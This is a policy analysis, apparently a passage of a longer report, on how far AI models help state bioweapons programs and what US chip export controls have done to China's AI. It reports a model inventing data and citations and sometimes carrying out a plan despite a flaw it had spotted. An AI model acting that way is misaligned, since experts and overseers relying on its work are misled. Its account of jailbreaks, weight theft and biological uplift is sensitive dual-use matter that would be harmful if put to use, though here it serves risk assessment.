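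Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect states to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. They add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. The argument is sensible, but nobody has published a measurement that would test it.

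### General models in the hands of novices

In early 2025, general models began to beat biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Seth Donoughe, who helped write the test, told TIME (*AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that a lack of expertise was one of the main reasons past attempts to make biological weapons had failed. If models could supply that expertise, novices should do better in a real laboratory.

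*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

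Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that completing the sequence required success in three separate tasks, so one or two lucky people could swing the outcome. It had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

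People with models did slightly better on the smaller steps. When growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little, but almost certainly did not give them the skills of a virologist.

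One reason the models didn't help more may be that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone's hands teaches more than reading a description. The models were also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts. They found frequent bad advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

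This affects how long the result will hold. Developers can fix a model's wrong answers, but a better chatbot can't fix participants' poor manual skills. The newest models the participants used came out in August 2025, days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. These novices also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Models often did better still without a novice. On the virology troubleshooting test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%.

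Neither study is very informative about a state program, because a state institute already employs people who can grow cells and answer each other's written questions. To explain their result, Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognize a wrong answer, ask a sharper question and use the part of the advice that is right. If bad advice was a large part of what held novices back, the same models could have helped trained scientists more.

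### General models in the hands of experts

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is sold to the public with safeguards that block advanced biology, while Mythos 5 is sold to a small number of vetted partners with relevant safeguards lifted.

Anthropic judges chemical and biological risk against two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and then use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, though it describes the CB-2 judgment as much less clear than for earlier models.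 It also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Those two statements don't contradict each other, because CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists, not speeding up the ones a program already has. A state with good scientists could gain a lot from a model that falls short of the threshold. Anthropic expects that Mythos 5 could accelerate expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company policies, notes that an earlier version of the threshold dealt with help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the old wording is closer to what matters for a state program. The finding that Mythos 5 didn't cross the new threshold therefore shouldn't reassure anyone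 worried about states.

A defensive exercise pointed most strongly toward CB-2. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models and planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three nonspecialist teams produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams. The teams finished in 16 hours, but independent graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

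This is impressive, but with only six teams, luck could have greatly affected the result, and no team worked without the model for comparison. The time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measurement, and covers only planning. Cutting the time for one plan from an average of 72.5 working days to two would save about 70 of the roughly 1,250 working days in a five-year program, or less than 6%. A program that needed many plans one after another would save more, though less if its scientists could draw up the next plan while waiting for an experiment.

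Anthropic also had specialists red-team the model, probing it for dangerous help. The chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, and experts in both fields described it as the strongest model they had evaluated. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did moderately better and felt that it had made up for expertise they lacked. Results were weaker in a trial with five biology teams, where reviewers found critical gaps in every team's plan.

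The experts also found that the model made arithmetic errors, invented data and citations, and stated made-up numbers as confidently as real ones. It produced optimistic plans that it withdrew when challenged, preferred complicated designs to simple ones, and underestimated how failures add up over a long laboratory program. It rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new. A good scientist would catch many of these mistakes, so they would hinder an institute less than a novice. The lack of new ideas would hinder an institute more, because a state that already has a program presumably knows the published literature.

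Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the model's biological designs before launch, so nobody knows whether they would work. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to release and perhaps another to have people think them powerful. Reviewers from the consulting firm Deloitte reached similar conclusions, but Anthropic ran the process and decided what the results meant.

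Anthropic makes the same distinction between users when assessing weaker models. It considers Claude Sonnet 5's help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons limited, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have the expertise. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5.1. If none exists, a foreign institute with an ordinary account would get much less help than the experts who tested Mythos 5.

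Some foreign institutes have apparently tried to use general models for research that could help build weapons. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse of its models. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five cases in the report of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the company didn't name the researchers or their institutions. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's later analysis.

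These cases suggest that government scientists find general models useful, but not that the models advanced a weapon. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that one blocked request was for help writing a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. Scientists also apply for grants to do legitimate research, and few secret weapons programs apply for them. Anthropic's examples involving conventional weapons are more direct. The New York Times describes attempts to use Claude to write software for designing weapons such as missiles and armed drones, with three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. An engineer can immediately run such software to see whether it works.

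According to Enikos, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that the effect of general models like Claude on biological risk had so far been "relatively limited". He thought models built specifically for biology might change that.

### What specialized tools have achieved in the laboratory

The evidence for specialized tools is stronger in one way than the evidence for general models, because scientists have made and tested many of the specialized tools' designs. ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. In laboratory tests, 97% of the antimicrobial peptides designed with EDEN showed activity. AlphaProteo, from Google DeepMind, designed proteins that attached to seven targets between 3 and 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. Chan and colleagues list these among many successes, nearly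 all with medical or industrial uses.

In 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the result as the first complete, functional genome composed with the help of generative AI.

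Moulange and colleagues argued in 2023 that specialized tools able to design new biological agents could make the worst possible weapons more harmful. General models mainly help less skilled people do what experts already can. A state with experts has little need for that help, so on this argument it should value the specialized tools more.

But designing a phage is much easier than designing a biological weapon. The team began with one of the smallest and best-studied phages, and still only about one design in twenty worked. Later work cited by Chan and colleagues found that Evo 2's viable phage designs stay close to known sequences. The team could identify the working designs by adding them to harmless bacteria and waiting, but nobody has an equally quick and safe way to learn how a new agent would behave in people. A disease-causing agent also needs several properties at once, some of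 which may work against each other. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

The evidence from chemistry is even weaker, since Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules their system proposed. A predicted toxicity score doesn't indicate whether a chemist can make the substance, whether it survives storage or whether a weapon could deliver it. Existing chemical weapons are deadly, so a state may not want new ones badly enough to solve these problems again.

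The Arc Institute and its partners tried to limit what Evo 2 can do by leaving viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the finished model further on data from such viruses and recovered a modest ability to make one kind of prediction about them. Leaving out data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. A government laboratory probably has its own suitable data and staff who can train a model, so this safeguard probably hinders it least.

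In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, published a risk index to identify which AI-enabled biological tools deserve concern. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the search behind the index found 1,107 such tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The assessors examined 57 leading tools in detail. More than 80% had at least one openly available component, and 61.5% of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open. The assessors found no correlation between how easily someone could misuse a tool and how tightly its developers controlled access to it.

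That makes specialized tools hard to keep from anyone. But the index doesn't show that downloading a tool is enough to produce a dangerous weapon. The assessors rated what a tool could contribute to misuse. A high rating means that the tool does a relevant task well, not that anyone has used its output to make something harmful or that the task was what held a weapons program back. The percentage for potentially dangerous tools is also based on a small number of tools, so a few different judgments would change it a lot.

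### General models that operate specialized tools

The choice between general and specialized models may be becoming outdated, because a general model can now pick a specialized tool, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. Chemists showed early versions of this in 2023 with ChemCrow and Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and laboratory robots. Combining the two addresses some of the weaknesses that Anthropic's experts found. For example, Mythos 5 often wrote molecular structures incorrectly, but ordinary chemistry software can check them.

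Biologists have since extended this idea. CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents for planning gene-editing experiments, guided junior researchers through successful experiments. In another study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences in all three validation experiments. Chan and colleagues report both results and note that Claude, working on its own, has designed binding proteins that laboratory tests confirmed.

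General models are also catching up with specialized tools on the tasks those tools are designed for. Anthropic gave its models 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and asked which would assemble properly. Its recent models, reasoning from general knowledge alone, beat the protein model ESM-2 applied in the simplest way. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every version of the test. It outperformed earlier Claude models especially when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, which led the older models to make errors.

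ESM-2 dates from 2022, and a specialist with a newer tool might have beaten Mythos 5. General models now seem competitive on some protein tasks, but they may not have made specialized tools unnecessary.

General models may also build better specialized ones. Anthropic reported in its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained a model that outperformed a recent one published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not yet published the results. If they hold up, a country with a good general model would need less computing power for its specialized ones.

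An institute with programmers and computational biologists can already run the specialized tools, so a general model would only save it time. A country with few such people would gain more, because the model could do work for which it had no staff. The model's poor judgment is a problem in both cases. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. An experienced team would be more likely to stop it, so the countries that most need the model's help would also have the most trouble using it safely.

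Robots might also eventually relieve the shortage of laboratory time. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. But growing cells is a standard procedure, and a robot needs someone to install, supply and repair it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or made a dangerous biological agent without supervision. Evidence about a state using AI agents in a secret program would be harder to find.

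### What follows for chip controls

The case for chip controls is strongest if general models help a weapons program most, since only general frontier models need the largest clusters. Even then, the help a program gets depends on the best model it can use, which may be better than the best one its country can train. Its scientists can download a published model or use an American company's model through an account until the company notices, or their government can steal the weights. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, although it doesn't believe that such states are making this a priority.

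Chip controls would affect Iran and North Korea indirectly. Neither is likely to train a frontier model with or without the controls, so the models they can use in private depend largely on what Chinese and other companies publish. If the controls make Chinese models worse, every government that relies on those models gets a worse one. Supporters of the controls seldom mention this benefit, which would shrink if American companies published strong models.

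If specialized tools help most, chip controls do very little, because a state can train or download nearly all of these tools anyway. To keep them from a weapons program, a government would have to restrict the data, the finished models or the laboratory work that follows, and would need help from many other governments.

The combined view is harder to translate into policy, because the general model then needs only to be good enough to run the tools. O4-mini-high, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote working robot instructions in 2025. A program that needed only this would gain little from the best model of 2026, and withholding chips wouldn't hurt it. Good judgment seems to require a more capable model. Only the newest and most capable of Anthropic's models reliably ignored misleading data, and expert reviewers found a great deal to correct even in Mythos 5's work. If a program needs a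 model it can trust to run a long series of experiments, chip controls could delay it for as long as only the largest models have that ability.

Laboratory work could make all three answers irrelevant. A program that is waiting for test results gains nothing from a better model unless the model helps it choose better tests. AI could help an experienced institute most by improving that choice. Specialized models could do so through more accurate predictions, and general models through better decisions about what to try next. The published evidence is stronger for the predictions, because scientists have checked many of them in the laboratory.

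For a country like China, with large institutes and many trained biologists, specialized tools look more likely to let scientists do something they couldn't do before, while general models would mostly save them time. Chip controls can affect only the general models, so they can take away only some of that saved time. How much they take away depends on how far the best models available to Chinese scientists lag behind the best American ones.

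## What the controls have done to China's general-purpose AI

American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. Export controls probably explain part of the gap. But Chinese companies also have less money than their American rivals, and they have found several ways to make up for a lack of chips, so the size of the gap doesn't directly measure the controls' effect.

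### Measured gaps

Epoch AI estimates how many months one group of models trails another using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Neither figure measures China's lag specifically, because the open-weight group includes models from any country and excludes closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

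The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158, with a range of 155 to 166. Since those ranges overlap, the true gap could easily be a few months longer or shorter.

The US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It chose its tests in advance, and two of them used unpublished questions. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind.

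The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and it disputes CAISI's finding that the gap is widening. An independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding fairly steady. But *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

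Two other estimates cover only hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (or Zhipu), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on similar skills.

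| Source | Models compared | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | General | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American | Five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed, any country | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and best closed | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
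| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and best closed | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Comparing scores instead of dates can make the gap look tiny, because a few points can represent months of work when the leading models all score well. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, 3% below the best American model's 83.4. However, only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

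Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese models' scores, so not all of that gap is new.

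For biological and chemical weapons, a model's knowledge of science matters more than its average across all fields, and CAISI found a much smaller gap in science. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of advanced questions in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. On a test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. A Chinese chemist who mainly wanted answers to scientific questions lost little by using DeepSeek.

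### What else changes the gap

To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how good Chinese models would have been without them. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it provides no baseline from before them.

Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have had less computing power, because they have less money. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, some Chinese developers have had the money for chips but couldn't buy any that were good enough. DeepSeek's founder,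 Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chinese companies have also reduced the controls' impact by stockpiling chips before new rules took effect, and since then by using smuggled chips and renting others abroad. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't let China buy. A narrow gap between Chinese and American AI may therefore exist because companies get around the controls, which would make it weak evidence of how much chips matter.

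Distillation narrows the gap without extra chips. A developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation aggressively to extract the abilities of American models. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

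80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if computing power were the only difference. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. If both estimates are right, the shortage of computing power sets China back about twice as far as the visible gap suggests. But the controls caused only part of that shortage, so they don't account for all 13 months.

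Training compute predicts a model's ranking less well than these estimates might suggest. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a score of 148 and estimates its training compute at 5.8e24 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 with an estimated 5e26 FLOP, about 86 times as much. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and other American companies got better results than xAI with less compute. Still, a developer that is half a year behind can learn from published methods and stronger models' answers, so it needs far less compute to reach the same level.

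Chinese models could fall further behind even if China's supply of chips doesn't change. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware projects that such measures, together with tighter rules on renting chips, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. If that happened, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole change to chip controls.

### How much computing China has and can make

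The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and makes about 50 times as much. Such comparisons are rough because outsiders can't count smuggled chips accurately and have to decide whether China's total should include a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

Those two ratios differ largely because China uses American chips. If Chinese companies had only Chinese chips, their disadvantage would eventually approach fifty to one. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. There is reason for some caution about these numbers, because 80,000 Hours supports slowing AI development and uses them to argue that the controls give the United States room to do so.

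Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Some outside analysts thought it could make several times as many, partly because it had stockpiled components from Taiwan. Cambricon and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce manufacturing capacity.

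Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They can produce decent chips with older machines, but each chip takes more steps to make and more chips come out faulty. Memory is the other obstacle. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

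Huawei's chips are also slower. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do a thousand trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's newest chip, the Rubin R200, is 17 to 25 times as fast as the 950DT.

Chinese chips are harder to use than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. They could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost if they had to.

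China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. But extra power is no use without chips and memory to run on it, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Executives at Alibaba and Tencent had complained of too little computing power before BIS tightened its rules on renting it in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, then said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Zhipu, which had earlier limited sign-ups for its coding product, has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips.

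These companies are probably not all exaggerating their chip shortages. They have a reason to blame the controls when their products disappoint, but admitting to a shortage also tells customers and investors that they can't meet demand. DeepSeek is also rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, which it would have little reason to do if it could get enough of Nvidia's.

A company needs chips for much more than one big training run. Developers also test ideas in smaller experiments, and after a model's main training they use "post-training" to improve its reasoning and tool use. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Qian also says the chip shortage leaves Chinese researchers less free to test new ideas, which makes it harder to attract Chinese scientists back from the United States.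 The controls may slow Chinese companies more by preventing thousands of experiments than by preventing any particular training run.

### The H200 rule and what reached China

To qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast a large model runs. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed them.

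The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions. For each type of chip, a company can send at most half as many to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers, and its exports must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer has to prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go to the United States first, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

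BIS gave mainly competitive reasons for the change. It wrote that the rule was needed to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI and that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* adds that officials seem to have hoped the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

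In practice, Beijing restricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chips more than Washington did. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, with a limit of 75,000 chips, apparently per buyer. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not delivered any by then because the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Officials in Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that someone might tamper with H200s passing through the United States.

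Some chips reached China later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the H200's generation to China in the three months to October 25. If these were all H200s at roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, but Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from that model. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

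The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Some may have been sold in other quarters, or the estimate may be too high.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She didn't explain why or say whether shipments would resume. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that BIS had issued its new remote-access rule the day before, and that Huang, who had campaigned for the sales, had left Nvidia the previous week.

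For much of 2026, Chinese companies were short of chips that the American government was willing to let them buy. The controls still denied them Blackwell and Rubin chips, but the Chinese government chose to prolong part of the shortage. That complicates any claim about what the controls did to Chinese AI that year.

### Evidence on backfire

There is good evidence that the controls have begun to help Chinese chipmakers, as the backfire argument predicts. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's chips could make those chips easier for others to use. The analyst who measured the 3% gap on LiveBench attributed China's progress partly to its researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese chips.

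But Chinese chipmakers are now limited by a lack of high-bandwidth memory and better machines, not a lack of customers. Huawei could probably sell every AI chip it can make. Extra revenue should eventually help Chinese companies develop their own memory and machines, so the controls on these largely determine how long the chip controls take to backfire. Four years after the first chip rule, China's output is about a fiftieth of America's, which suggests that it will take a long time.

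The H200 sales also partly tested whether selling American chips to China would weaken its desire for independence. Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, even though the H200 is several times as powerful as the H20, which China could buy before. In December 2025, officials had already considered requiring companies to show that they were also buying Chinese chips before importing H200s.

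Critics may be right that years of changing American rules convinced Beijing not to depend on Nvidia. The test can't rule this out because it came after the controls had done any such damage. It does suggest that Washington can't undo the damage by selling more chips. The evidence so far is that the controls have increased China's determination to make AI chips much more than its ability to make them. It probably won't be clear until the 2030s whether they have also brought forward the date when China no longer needs Nvidia.

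### Large training runs and small ones

One Chinese company's 10,000 H200s can do about 1e25 FLOP in a month at 40% of peak speed. At that rate, they could supply the training compute for a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, but would need four years for Grok 4. The 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong could match Grok 4's training compute in less than a month, if someone could connect and power them all.

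Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese companies' training runs fit this pattern. Its figures for leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in late 2025 and early 2026 range from 4.2e24 to 5.8e24 FLOP. Its highest estimate for a Chinese model is a speculative 1.5e25, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, compared with 6.6e25 for GPT-5. Chinese companies may have done larger runs since then. But up to that point they trained models of around 1e25 FLOP without apparent difficulty, and there is little sign that they trained any above 1e26.

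The Chinese government wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to repeat the training of Evo 2, the largest biological model with a published estimate of training compute. If Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, each half as fast as an H100, one percent of them could do the training in about two months, although poor software might slow this down.

The controls therefore mainly affect the companies competing to build the best general models. They have probably slowed those companies by some months, and would have slowed them more without distillation and leaks. The controls may raise the price for a Chinese weapons institute that wants to train its own model with less than about 1e25 FLOP, but China still has more than enough chips to do it.

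## Whether smuggled and uncontrolled chips are enough for a weapons program

A weapons institute needs far fewer chips than a company competing at the frontier, so a supply too small for Alibaba or Tencent could be enough for it. In China, it could draw on the hundreds of thousands of controlled chips that smugglers have brought in, or on the many gaming cards and older chips that the export rules don't cover. Russia, Iran and North Korea have fewer options, because they face much broader sanctions and make no competitive AI chips of their own.

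### Estimates of smuggling to China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025 but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It measures chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this figure is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by an H100's, which ignores differences in memory and software.

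Epoch AI estimated the amount of AI computing power smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions outside China, subtracts an allowance for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, assuming for 2024 between 38 and 150 sellers who each handled about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

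| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

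The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes its median estimate, about 140,000 chips of all types in 2024, as an extrapolation rather than a sum of confirmed cases.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI guesses, partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all chip smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. The documented allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. One involves servers made by the California company Super Micro Computer, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that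 has fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. If Megaspeed's missing chips are found outside China, the documented total will fall by more than a third.

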